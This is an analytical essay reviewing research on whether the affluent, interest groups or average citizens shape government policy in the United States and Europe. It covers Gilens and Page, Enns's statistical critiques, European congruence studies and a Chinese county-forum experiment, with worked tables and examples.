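Average citizens appear influential when the model leaves out the affluent, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the affluent are included. The coefficients for the affluent and for lobbies hardly change when all three groups are in the model, so the influence of the affluent doesn't seem to come from agreeing with lobbies. When one in five affluent people supported a proposal, its predicted chance of adoption was about 18%, compared with about 45% when four in five did. The same increase in support among average citizens made almost no difference if the positions of the affluent and lobbies stayed the same.

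Interest groups did not speak for the public either, since their positions had almost no correlation with average citizens' opinions. Gilens and Page concluded that the evidence favoured economic-elite domination and biased pluralism over the two majoritarian theories. When they separated business groups from mass-membership groups, such as unions and the retirees' organization AARP, the coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups. The paper's abstract describes mass-based groups, like average citizens, as having "little or no independent influence", which seems too strong for a coefficient more than half as large as that of business groups.

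### What "little or no independent influence" means

"Independent" influence means influence apart from that of the affluent and interest groups. In Gilens and Page's model, two proposals with the same support among the affluent and the same backing from interest groups have almost the same chance of adoption, even if one is popular with average citizens and the other is not. Average citizens still often get what they want, because they agree with the affluent on most things. Gilens and Page acknowledged this and called it "democracy by coincidence".

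They did think the coincidence was a poor substitute for influence, because people who get their way only when others agree with them have no protection if the others change their minds. They also found that majorities who wanted change often didn't get it. The government adopted about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority wanted, and about 43% of those that 80% of the public wanted.

The three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in whether the government adopted a proposal. The rest reflects measurement error and factors the model leaves out, such as which party held power, what a policy cost, and whether anyone in Congress cared enough to push it. So the study compares the influence of three groups, but it doesn't show that the affluent and the lobbies decide most of what the government does.

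Much of this was lost when the paper became famous. Newspapers around the world reported that Princeton researchers had found America to be an oligarchy, which isn't how Gilens and Page put their conclusion. But they could be blunt too, writing in a later article excerpted on Election Law Blog that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does". A reader could easily take this to mean that policy usually goes against what those Americans want.

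### The very rich

The "economic elites" in this research include households at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $146,000 in 2012. Such a household might be a school principal married to a nurse. Enns notes that people at this level resemble the median household much more than they resemble multimillionaires, in both income and occupation. The high-income group in Bartels's Senate study was even broader, with nearly three in ten respondents.

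Researchers couldn't identify the few very rich people who did answer these surveys, because the top income bracket typically began at about $100,000, according to Demos. Gilens acknowledged that the policy preferences of the rich were largely unknown. In a 2017 book, he and Page said they suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires who fund campaigns had much of the influence they had detected. They can't test this with their data, which contain no separate measure of what such people want.

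For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), Page, Bartels and Jason Seawright compared interviews of 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area with surveys of the general public. The interviewees had an average wealth of about $14 million and an average income of over $1 million a year. Only 19% of them thought the federal government should make sure that everyone who wants a job can find one, compared with 68% of the public. About spending whatever is necessary to give all children good public schools, 35% of the wealthy and 87% of the public agreed. A minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty had the support of 40% of the wealthy and 78% of the public.

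They were also unusually active in politics. About two thirds had given money to a campaign or political organization in the past year, and about half had recently contacted a member of Congress or a congressional office. These differences from the public are much bigger than those usually found at the 90th percentile, though mostly in the same direction. But the survey was a pilot for a national study, and its 83 respondents, all from one city, can't represent the American rich. It also recorded what wealthy people wanted without testing whether they got it.

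Billionaires are harder still to survey. In the interview *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*, Page said that "you can't just knock on Bill Gates's door" and expect half an hour of his time. He and his colleagues instead used software to collect everything on the web that the 100 wealthiest American billionaires had said or done about politics. In *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe reported that most had said almost nothing in public about taxes or Social Security, though many gave money to political causes. Nobody could estimate a slope for the very rich, as Gilens had for the affluent, without knowing their positions on hundreds of separate proposals.

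## Does the finding of affluent influence survive its critics?

The finding survives in a weaker form. Gilens's most famous claim was that when the affluent disagree with everyone else, policy follows the affluent and ignores the rest. Supporting that claim requires separating the influence of groups whose opinions are nearly identical, and his data don't allow that. But his critics haven't shown that the groups have equal influence either, and their own figures show that proposals pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do. The argument is now about why that happens and whether it counts as an advantage.

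### When the groups disagree

The most direct check is to count how often each group gets its way when the two disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this for Gilens's 1,779 proposals in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017). Most affluent people and most middle-income people wanted different outcomes on only 185 proposals, about one in ten. The affluent got their way on 98 of these (53%) and the middle on 87 (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

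These wins include proposals that failed. A group that opposes a proposal wins if nothing happens, and in Congress nothing usually does.

| Majority positions | Adopted | Not adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent in favour, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 37% |
| Middle in favour, affluent opposed | 20 | 58 | 26% |

Sixty-seven of the middle's 87 wins were proposals that failed. The middle also opposed more of the 185 proposals than the affluent did, which gave it an advantage. If Congress had passed the same number of proposals at random, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. The 53% figure therefore understates how well the affluent did, although the difference between 37% and 26% is only borderline statistically significant.

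The pattern is sharper when the poor (the 10th income percentile) are included.

| Groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 19% |
| Middle only | 24 | 38% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20% |
| Poor and affluent | 16 | 31% |
| Middle and affluent | 97 | 34% |
| All three | 881 | 40% |

Proposals that only the affluent wanted passed almost as often as proposals that everyone wanted. Proposals that the poor and the middle wanted, but the affluent didn't, passed no more often than proposals that nobody wanted. Several rows contain few proposals, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the pattern looks like a veto by the affluent. Branham and colleagues describe the inequalities as limited, because majorities of all three groups agreed on 80% of proposals and no group always got its way, though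 Gilens could cite the same table to defend his finding.

The affluent won some liberal policies as well as conservative ones. Among the proposals that passed despite the middle's objections and had a clear ideological direction, 15 were conservative and eight were liberal, including one that widened access to the abortion pill RU-486.

### Is agreeing with the affluent enough?

*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argues that people can get what they want by coincidence even when their support for a policy differs a lot from that of the affluent. Suppose 72% of middle-income people want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while among the affluent the figures are 60% and 40%. The groups differ by 12 points on both proposals, but both support school funding more. A government with time for only one proposal would choose school funding whichever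 group it listened to.

In Gilens's data, support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles differed by more than 10 points on 18% of the proposals, and even on those the two groups' support had a correlation of 0.68. Enns then predicted the chances of adoption under a hypothetical government that ignored the affluent and gave the middle the influence Gilens had estimated for the affluent. About two thirds of these predictions fell within the margin of error around the original ones.

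This test is easy to pass because the margins of error are wide. Two groups can also rank proposals similarly even when their majorities disagree about one of them. In the schools example, most middle-income people want a higher minimum wage and most affluent people don't. If the government has time for both proposals, it matters a great deal which group it listens to.

The same exercise gave a very different result for political parties. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by more than 10 points on 72% of proposals from 1999 to 2002. When Enns gave the Democrats the influence he had estimated for the Republicans, 76% of the predictions fell outside the margin of error. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) similarly found, from 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015, that senators who had to choose between their party and the affluent usually chose their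 party. Poor people got what they wanted more often from Democrats. Rich people got it more often from Republicans, but only if other Republican constituents agreed.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered that people can like a result without having influenced it. He also thought the coincidence was too weak to satisfy the middle class, since the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied that this figure came from about 5% of the proposals, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

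Twenty outcomes are few, but they could include a higher minimum wage, which matters more to a low-paid worker than dozens of other laws. Enns has a plausible explanation of why middle-income voters haven't rebelled: they mostly get what the affluent get. But Gilens's worry about what happens when the groups' opinions diverge matters more for institution-directed AI, because such AI will face issues on which nobody yet knows whether rich and poor will agree.

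### Noise in the surveys

Bartels's study of senators has different weaknesses. Bhatti and Erikson (2008), in *How Poorly are the Poor Represented in the US Senate?*, found that its results depended on how he numbered the ideology scale. Bartels had multiplied each income group's average conservatism by its share of the state's respondents. On his scale, from −1 to +1, a perfectly moderate group averages 0, so the result is 0 whatever the group's size. On the survey's original scale, from 1 to 7, the same group averages 4, so the result mostly measures the group's size. When Bhatti and Erikson used the 1-to-7 scale for the same opinions, senators appeared to respond about equally to all three income groups.

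Adding the groups' shares to the equation as separate variables fixed the problem. Both scales then gave Bartels's original result, that the poor had no detectable influence, so his finding survived this criticism.

Bhatti and Erikson repeated Bartels's analysis with better data and found no statistical evidence for his conclusion that senators represented income groups unequally. Bartels's survey had on average only 48 low-income, 68 middle-income and 54 high-income respondents per state. Bhatti and Erikson calculated that between 50% and 59% of the variation in each group's average from state to state was sampling noise. They repeated the analysis first with 155,000 respondents from the Annenberg election surveys of 2000 and 2004, and then with exit polls from 2004.

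They didn't conclude that representation was equal. One reason they found no difference was that the opinions of rich and poor people within a state were almost impossible to separate. But they had a theoretical reason to doubt that the poor had no influence. Poor people can vote for senators who share their views and against senators who don't, which would give them some representation even if senators never thought about them. Many poor people do vote, so their influence would be zero only if they paid no attention to how their senators behave.

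A more innocent explanation for Bartels's pattern is also possible. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that in his own research, whether a state was Republican or Democratic tracked the politics of its richer voters much more closely than that of its poorer voters. Richer voters' views would then predict how their state's senators vote even if the senators paid those voters no special attention.

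### How much of the overlap is error?

Without their correction for shared survey errors, Gilens and Page's equation suggested that more support among average citizens sharply reduced a proposal's chances, a result they called implausible. The correction brought the estimated influence of average citizens close to zero.

Omar Bashir, then a political scientist at Princeton, tested the method in 2015 with simulated data. He set the true coefficient for average citizens at 0.41 and found that the method estimated it to be near zero in more than 20% of his simulations. Gilens replied that collinearity makes estimates less precise without pushing them up or down, and that the published margins of error already allowed for it. He also reran Bashir's code and found two faults. Bashir had converted the simulated outcomes to yes or no after setting the coefficient, which reduced its true value to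 about 0.30. He had then kept only the 2,500 or so simulated datasets, out of 50,000, that most resembled the real one, and the average estimate in those was 0.11. Without these two steps, the method estimated a coefficient near zero for average citizens less than 1% of the time.

Gilens made the stronger case in that exchange. But Bashir accepted the correction for shared error in the simulation, and Enns later showed in the supplement to his 2026 paper that the answer depends on that correction. Correcting for shared error makes the two groups' opinions look less alike, while correcting for random error makes them look more alike, because random error hides some of their similarity. Enns reran Gilens and Page's equation with each correction separately and then with both.

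| Errors removed | Average citizens | Affluent | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (Gilens and Page's method) | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

With the second correction, average citizens dominate and the affluent have no detectable influence. The third correction gives nonsensical results. Only the estimate for interest groups stays roughly the same, so the finding that they matter is much more robust than the comparison between income groups.

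Enns also thinks that Gilens overestimated the shared error. Gilens had compared 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters asked in the same year. When rich and poor answers shifted together between versions, he treated the shift as error. But in one pair, the first question was about making privacy violations a crime, and the second was about penalties that could put companies out of business. Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16 points lower in all three income groups, probably because people liked that policy less. Enns tried 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12% of them, the poor or the middle had a clearly positive influence, and 56% gave either that result or an implausible negative one. Gilens's conclusion held in the rest, so the test gives good reason to distrust his method but doesn't show that the groups had equal influence.

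### Simpson's paradox

Gilens's other method kept only proposals with a preference gap above 10 points. It seemed to avoid these difficulties, and its agreement with the first method was reassuring. In May 2026, Enns argued that this second method was also misleading because of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each part of the data shrinks, vanishes or reverses when the parts are pooled.

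In an invented example with six batches of proposals, the affluent like the Kind A proposals more than the poor do, and the poor like the Kind B proposals more than the affluent do. The preference gap is always 25 points.

| Kind | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| A | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| A | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 25% | 25% |
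| B | 60% | 35% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 45% | 35% |

Within each kind, ten more points of support from either group go with five more points of adoption, so both slopes are 0.5. Pooling all six batches raises the slope to about 0.65 for the affluent and lowers it to about −0.27 for the poor, which makes the government appear to do the opposite of what poor people want. This happens because Kind A proposals pass more often and have less support among the poor. A single line through all six batches therefore mixes the effect of support with the difference between the kinds.

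Gilens's restricted data have the same structure. If the poor support a proposal at least 10 points more than the affluent do, at least 10% of the poor must support it. If they support it at least 10 points less, at most 90% of them can. Keeping only proposals with a large gap therefore separates the two kinds of proposal by how much the poor support them. The restricted data also contain more proposals that the affluent prefer, and those pass more often.

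To see how much this mattered, Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets that matched the real one in their averages, range and overlap of opinion. He gave support from the poor and support from the affluent the same effect on adoption, with a slope of 0.164 each. As in the real data, proposals that the affluent preferred also started with a higher chance of adoption. He then applied Gilens's method to these datasets.

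| | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the artificial data | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| What Gilens's method finds in the artificial data | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| What Gilens found in the real data | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The method could therefore have produced Gilens's result even if support from each group had counted equally.

Enns next removed the imbalance from the real proposals by matching. He paired each proposal that the affluent preferred with one that the poor preferred and that had a similar level of support, and dropped those without a match. All the remaining proposals still had a preference gap above 10 points. The slope for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.44, while the slope for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. When Enns compared the middle with the affluent in the same way, the slope for the middle rose from about zero to 0.66, though only 166 proposals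 remained.

He also kept all 723 proposals on which the poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 points and added a variable for which group preferred each one. In this group-intercept model, each kind of proposal can have its own starting chance of adoption, as Kinds A and B do in the example. The slopes were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The slope for the middle was 0.25, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

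Other studies have used the same restriction to compare men and women. One found that women's preferences had essentially no relationship with policy, and another found that policy moved against them. It would be strange for politicians to ignore women, who make up more than half the electorate and vote at higher rates than men. Enns applied the group-intercept model to both sets of data and found clear positive slopes for women. He found that the restriction also made federal policy look unresponsive to Democrats and independents. These results make it hard to trust the method's finding that the poor have no influence.

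### What the corrected data can't show

Enns warns against reading the corrected slopes of 0.33 and 0.31 as proof that rich and poor have equal influence. To show why, he applied his own matching correction to three simulated governments, one that responded equally to both groups, one that responded only to the affluent and one that responded only to the poor.

| Simulated government | Slope found for the poor | Slope found for the affluent |
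|---|---|---|
| Responds equally to both | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Responds only to the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Responds only to the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The results are practically the same. Even on proposals with a large preference gap, the two groups' support has a correlation of 0.60, so each group's slope partly reflects the other group's influence. The group-intercept model has the same problem. Gilens's method can fail to detect real influence, and the corrected methods can produce false positives.

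These results can't establish that democracy is working better than people think, though it might be, as the podcast Strength In Numbers suggested when introducing its interview with Enns. Enns has removed the best-known evidence that the government ignores poor and middle-income people, but the data would look much the same if it did ignore them.

### Why do proposals the affluent prefer pass more often?

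In Enns's group-intercept model, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do have much higher odds of adoption than proposals that the poor like more. The odds are about twice as high when the two proposals being compared have the same support among the affluent, and more than three times as high when they have the same support among the poor.

The same thing happens when the two majorities agree. In Branham and colleagues' figures, proposals that most middle-income and most affluent people supported passed 44% of the time if the affluent favored them more and 35% if the middle-income group did. Proposals that both majorities opposed passed 28% of the time if the affluent opposed them less than the middle-income group did, and 17% if they opposed them more.

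Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed, since this "sounds pretty close to the general understanding" of Gilens's work. Enns gave two answers. The first was that this would be a different kind of advantage from the one Gilens described. Robert Erikson had suggested in 2015 that proposals preferred by poorer people may face more political obstacles even if politicians do not choose to ignore the poor. For instance, organized interests might oppose these proposals, or politicians might dislike them for their own reasons.

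His second answer was that it may not be an advantage. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The model gives this proposal a better chance of passing because support was higher among the affluent, but most of them opposed it, so a better chance would have hurt them. In another example, 84% of the affluent supported giving the president a line-item veto and 84% supported putting $600 billion of budget surpluses into Medicare. The model gives the veto a better chance because fewer poor people wanted it. Enns asks why the affluent should count as advantaged when one of two proposals equally popular with them does worse.

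This works better for the Medicare cut than as a general defence. An advantage doesn't have to help a group on every proposal. On the 185 proposals where majorities of the affluent and the middle wanted opposite things, those the affluent favoured passed more often. We can see who gained from that comparison without using a model.

Enns also finds it absurd to suppose that politicians compare rich and poor support for each proposal, since they don't have such detailed polls. But they wouldn't need them. The six batches in the invented example also fit this rule exactly:

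Share adopted = 15 + (0.6 × Affluent support) − (0.1 × Support among the poor)

For the first batch, that is 15 + 27 − 2 = 40. A government following this rule doesn't compare how much each group likes a proposal. It gives a lot of weight to the affluent and slightly negative weight to the poor, perhaps because its members are affluent and mostly hear from affluent people. An analyst who sorts the proposals into two kinds will find equal slopes of 0.5 and may conclude that the two groups are equally influential, even though the sorting hides most of the inequality. The real data are far messier than these six invented batches, but they have the same ambiguity. The higher pass rate could come from something outside public opinion, or from affluent influence that the sorting hides.

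For people who live under the government's decisions, the pattern matters more than its cause. If the proposals of the affluent pass more easily because of lobbies, the affluent have less power than Gilens thought, but poorer people still see fewer of their preferred changes become law. Anyone trying to fix the problem does need to know the cause, because limits on lobbying would do little if the pattern exists because most legislators are rich.

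### The whole public, lobbies and the very rich

Since the income groups are so hard to separate, Enns suggests using Gilens's data to study the public as a whole. Public opinion is almost uncorrelated with the positions of business groups, so collinearity doesn't hinder the comparison. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, he estimates coefficients of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. (These are changes in the log odds of adoption, so they aren't comparable with Gilens and Page's coefficients.) The difference between the estimates for the public and business groups is too small to be statistically reliable.

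This is good evidence that popular proposals do better even after accounting for what lobbies want. It doesn't show whose support makes the difference, because the general public's opinions correlate equally strongly (0.95) with those of the affluent and those of the poor. If Congress listened only to the affluent, the public as a whole would still appear influential.

None of these results rules out disproportionate influence by the very rich. Enns compared the opinions of the general public with those of the wealthy Chicagoans whom Page, Bartels and Seawright had interviewed, and found a correlation of 0.67 across 66 policy questions. In Gilens's data, the opinions of the affluent and the middle have a correlation of 0.94. If both figures held for the same set of questions, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich could be at most about 0.88. The opinions of the affluent would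 then be closer to those of the middle than to those of the very rich. Enns thinks it is possible that billionaires and the largest corporations often get their way against the wishes of everyone else, including the affluent.

More analysis of the same 1,779 proposals is unlikely to settle much of this. Enns recommends experiments with legislators, studies of where campaign money goes, and direct surveys of particular groups. Researchers can also measure opinion with referendum results instead of polls. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's poorest and wealthiest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals, and didn't find that poorer people were less well represented. But poor neighbourhoods contain some affluent voters, and most laws that Congress passes never appear on a ballot.

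## Do other countries show the same gap between rich and poor?

Most democracies studied show a gap in the same direction. Policy in Europe matches the preferences of richer people slightly better than those of poorer people, and some studies find a larger gap there than in the United States. Institution-directed AI outside the United States is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem. The size of the gap is much less certain because estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. In one rival account, the middle class decides how much governments spend. Evidence from states without free elections covers only whether officials answer individual requests.

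### Thirty European countries

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, collected about 3,000 policy proposals from surveys in thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017. About two million people had given their views on subjects from same-sex marriage to nuclear power. Research assistants checked whether each government had made the change five years later. Persson and Sundell compared the bottom fifth of earners, the middle three fifths and the top fifth.

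Their measure of congruence is based on the percentage of a group that agreed with the government's decision, not on whether a majority did. If the government adopts a proposal, congruence is the percentage that favoured it. If the government doesn't, it is the percentage that opposed it. Suppose 70% of poor people and 40% of rich people want a cap on rents, and the rest oppose it. If the government introduces the cap, congruence is 70% for the poor and 40% for the rich. If it doesn't, congruence is 30% for the poor and 60% for the rich.

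| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for change | 51.3% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Average congruence | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| How often the group's majority got its way | 40% | 51% | 48% |

The gap in average congruence between rich and poor is only 3.4 points, but it is persistent. The rich did better than the poor on 64% of the proposals and in 92% of the years, and the middle group's average fell between theirs. When majorities are counted instead, the middle group did best and the poor did much worse than both other groups. Persson and Sundell trust this count less, because a small change in a question's wording can push a group from 49% to 51% and turn a loss into a win.

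Some of the gap probably comes from status quo bias. Poorer people supported change slightly more often, and a government that does nothing suits whichever group wants change less. If governments had adopted none of the proposals, the 3.3-point difference in support would have produced a 3.3-point gap in congruence even without favouritism. If they adopted a third of them, which is roughly the rate in Gilens's American data, that difference would account for about 1.1 points of the 3.4-point gap.

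Congruence differed more between countries than between income groups. For the poor, it was just over 50% in Switzerland and about 58% in Denmark and Portugal, where it was over 60% for the rich. Poor Danes had about the same congruence as the average rich European.

Persson and Sundell also tested four common explanations for the gap: high economic inequality, weak campaign finance rules, low union membership and low turnout. None had a detectable relationship with it. They concluded that the causes probably lie in particular issues or individuals rather than in whole political systems, where researchers have been looking.

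The null results are weaker than that conclusion suggests. The tests mostly compare each country with itself over time, so they measure whether the gap grew as union membership fell, for example, not whether countries with strong unions have smaller gaps. The turnout figures are for whole countries and don't show how many poor people voted. The campaign finance measure covers only whether campaigns have to disclose their donations, on a scale from 0 to 4. Moving from one end of that scale to the other widens the estimated gap by about one point, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The test therefore can't rule out that strict disclosure rules nearly eliminate the gap, or that they more than double it.

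### Left and right governments in four countries

Several researchers had separately repeated Gilens's study in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and they later pooled their data. The pooled data cover nearly 2,000 proposals, the earliest from the 1960s, and record whether the government adopted each one within two years. In separate equations for each income group, the slope relating support to adoption was about half as steep for middle-income people as for the affluent, and about a quarter as steep for the poor. On proposals where support among the poor or the middle differed from support among the affluent by at least 10 points, policy didn't respond to the poor or the middle at all.

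The researchers preferred a different equation, which uses every proposal:

Chance of adoption = a + g × (Affluent support − Middle support) + m × Middle support

If g is positive, a proposal is more likely to pass when the affluent like it more than the middle does. It was positive in all four countries. The equation looks like a way around collinearity, but multiplying it out gives:

Chance of adoption = a + g × Affluent support + (m − g) × Middle support

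This is the ordinary equation with both groups' support in it, so the collinearity remains. A positive g still shows that proposals the affluent prefer pass more easily in Europe, as in the American pattern that survived Enns's criticism, but it doesn't show why.

The researchers also used the pooled data to compare governments by the share of cabinet posts that Social Democrats and Greens held.

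| Country | Tilt toward the affluent under left governments, all issues | Economic and welfare issues only |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Smaller, though the estimate is uncertain | No clear difference |
| Netherlands | Smaller | Smaller |
| Sweden | Roughly zero | Smaller |
| Norway | Larger | No clear difference |

The Norwegian result is odd because the tilt appeared only when the left was in power. One possible reason is that left-wing parties have courted well-off urban voters on the environment, immigration and cultural questions, where income doesn't divide people in the usual way. This pattern disappeared when the researchers looked only at economic and welfare issues.

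The effect of party also seems to have faded. Before 1998, right-leaning governments mainly followed the affluent on economic and welfare issues, while left-leaning governments also followed poor and middle-income people. After 1998 there was no detectable difference between them. This fits the common account that Social Democratic parties moved to the centre in the 1990s, but the German data begin only in 1998, so the two periods don't cover the same countries. Each country also had few governments to compare.

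A finding that Sweden's government mostly follows the affluent is compatible with its generous welfare state, partly because these studies measure which policy changes pass, not where policy started. If a government trims a generous pension because affluent people want it to, the pension may still be generous. Two countries' policy changes can therefore favor the affluent to the same degree while one country gives its poorer citizens much more. Proposals to reduce redistribution were also rarer and milder in the European surveys than in Gilens's American ones.

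### Social spending

Bartels looked for the same inequality in a single area of policy. In the Social Science Research Council's *Political Inequality in Affluent Democracies*, he combined 160 surveys from 30 democracies with changes in social spending over the following two years. Social spending here includes pensions, health, education and unemployment benefits. He allowed for national wealth, the share of older people and lasting differences between countries, then calculated a ratio:

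Low-income responsiveness ratio = effect of poor people's support ÷ effect of affluent people's support

A ratio of 1 means equal influence, and 0 means the poor have none. Bartels's main estimate was −0.86. Taken literally, this means that when poor people want more social spending, governments cut it by almost as much as they raise it when affluent people want more. He repeated the analysis for rich and less rich countries, federal and centralized ones, and countries with different electoral systems. The ratio was negative every time, ranging from −0.19 to −1.81. He estimated that this bias reduced the effective demand for social spending by 10–15% in most cases.

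Bartels's estimate of −0.86 for the poorest people would mean that dozens of governments deliberately do the opposite of what poor people ask, which is hard to believe. Gilens and Page got a similarly implausible negative estimate for average citizens before they corrected for survey errors, and Bartels warned that measurement error might have produced his extreme result too. His method also assumes that opinion changes in a straight line from the poorest to the richest. This makes a middle-income person's influence the average of the two ends, or (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −0.86) = 0.07, so the method could not detect a country run entirely for its middle class.

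### How much depends on the method?

In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021) systematically reviewed the literature, gathering 1,163 estimates of responsiveness from 25 studies. They sorted the comparisons between income groups by how strongly they favoured one group. The rich had more influence than the poor in about two thirds of comparisons, and the poor had more in 12%. The most common result, at 32% of comparisons, was also the most extreme, with policy following the rich and moving against the poor.

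That extreme result depends almost entirely on whether researchers estimate a separate equation for each income group or put all the groups into one equation. Elkjær and Klitgaard calculated how likely each choice was to produce a given result, after allowing for other differences between the studies.

| Result | Groups modelled separately | Groups modelled together |
|---|---|---|
| Policy follows the rich and moves against the poor | 8% | 59% |
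| Rich have more influence than the poor, by any amount | 68% | 88% |
| Policy follows the rich and moves against the middle | 9% | 15% |
| Rich have more influence than the middle, by any amount | 61% | 82% |

Defenders of the joint equation can answer that it should give a different result, because it removes coincidental representation. The critics reply that collinearity makes the equation unreliable. James Stimson, one of the political scientists behind the research on public mood, added that richer people tend to know more about politics, so surveys probably measure their opinions with less error. When two groups' opinions are nearly the same, an equation tends to show more influence for the group whose opinions are measured more accurately.

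Elkjær and Klitgaard tried to decide between these explanations by comparing regions. They argued that if joint equations revealed real differences in power, the choice of equation should matter less in Europe, where poorer people have more influence. It mattered equally in both regions, which suggests a statistical problem. But this reasoning depends on the assumption that poorer Europeans have more influence, which is much of what the studies are meant to test.

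The second row of the table is more informative because it uses separate equations, so collinearity can't explain the result. The rich still come out ahead of the poor about two times in three, although noisier data on poor people's opinions could explain some of that gap by flattening the slope for the poor.

The review also found that the extreme result was more common outside the United States, appearing in about seven in ten comparisons there and three in ten in the United States. Some of the difference arises because studies of other countries rely more on joint equations. When Elkjær and Klitgaard compared the rich with the middle class, the results inside and outside the United States were almost identical. Even this similarity is hard to explain if American campaign money is to blame for the gap, since European countries generally have cheaper campaigns, stronger unions and higher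 turnout.

### Does the middle class decide?

Bartels and Gilens both studied changes in policy. Elkjær and Iversen (2020) argue in *The Political Representation of Economic Interests* that studying changes makes the rich look powerful even where they aren't. They ask why Western European countries would spend almost a third of their national income on social programmes if the rich were in charge.

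To show how the mistake could arise, they simulated a country where the poor want the government to spend 50% of national income, the middle class 30% and the rich 10%. The government spends 30% on average, exactly what the middle class wants. It follows standard economic advice and spends a little more in recessions and a little less in booms. Rich people in the simulation understand this policy and want the same temporary changes. Some poor and middle-class people instead think a government should spend less in a recession, as a household would.

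Elkjær and Iversen then analysed the simulated data in the usual way, comparing changes in spending with changes in what each group wanted. Only the rich appeared to have any influence, but the simulated government had ignored them and spent three times as much as they wanted. They appeared influential because they followed the economics more closely than the other groups did. The average level of spending, 30%, was the correct guide to who was in charge.

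Real data from 21 democracies between 1985 and 2016 show a similar contrast. Only the preferences of the rich predicted changes in social spending over the next two years, while only middle-class support for reducing income differences predicted the level of spending. Where that support was ten points higher, social spending was higher by about two percentage points of national income.

This is a good reason not to infer long-run power from short-run changes, but the evidence for middle-class control is weaker. It comes from a joint equation with three similar groups, so the collinearity objection applies to Elkjær and Iversen as well as to Bartels. The survey question asked whether the government should reduce income differences, not how much it should spend. When Elkjær and Iversen allowed each country its own starting level, the estimate for the middle class fell by about two thirds and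 the estimate for the poor became clearly negative. Most of the support for their view therefore comes from differences between countries, which could have many other causes.

Evidence from Denmark supports the part about information. Elkjær found that Danish spending appeared to favour the rich about as much as Gilens had found in the United States, a surprising result in such an equal country. Affluent Danes had better economic information, and their views on spending moved more closely with the policies that governments follow in booms and recessions. In a separate set of surveys across democracies, 35% of people in the top fifth of incomes were highly informed about politics, compared with 19% in the bottom fifth.

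Better information could also make affluent people seem more influential than they are on other issues. They may hear which proposals politicians take seriously and adjust their views to match. But this doesn't easily explain the results by governing party, because it isn't obvious why poorer people would have listened to left-wing governments on welfare before 1998 and stopped afterwards.

In a later chapter, *Democracy, Class Interests, and Redistribution*, Elkjær and Iversen looked at who gains and loses from taxes and public spending instead of at public opinion. By that measure, the middle class kept its power even as incomes before tax became more unequal. This approach avoids the problems of opinion surveys, but a group can gain from a policy without having the power to bring it about.

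### Which results could be Simpson's paradox?

Enns's argument about Simpson's paradox applies wherever researchers keep only the proposals on which rich and poor disagree and then fit a single slope for each group. It therefore applies to the German and Dutch studies that copied Gilens's method, and to the pooled four-country result for proposals with a preference gap of at least 10 points. The finding that those governments ignore the poor and the middle class may be partly or wholly a statistical artifact. Applying Enns's corrections to the European data would help show how much of the finding remains.

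Persson and Sundell's averages avoid this problem because they include every proposal and don't involve a slope. Bartels's spending study and Elkjær and Iversen's don't select cases by disagreement either, so their main weakness is collinearity. The most trustworthy finding is therefore a modest one, that policy in Europe matches the preferences of the rich a few points better than those of the poor, partly because the poor want more change.

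### States without free elections

Researchers who study authoritarian governments often test whether officials answer requests, which is easier than tracing policy back to public opinion. A reply shows that an official paid attention to one person, but not that policy would change if more people wanted it to.

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request on the government web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. They wrote as an invented man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and that a local committee had refused them a cash benefit for poor households. They randomly added one of three messages to some of the posts.

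| Message added | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Others nearby have the same problem, and we will work out what to do together | 42% |
| I will have to report this to higher officials | 40% |
| I am a loyal, long-standing Communist Party member | 36% |

The increase for party members was small enough to be due to chance. Local officials seemed to worry more about unrest and their superiors than about the loyalty of the person asking. When a request hinted at collective action, they were also more likely to reply publicly. They had a lot of control over what the public saw, since fewer than 5% of the forums displayed new posts before someone reviewed them.

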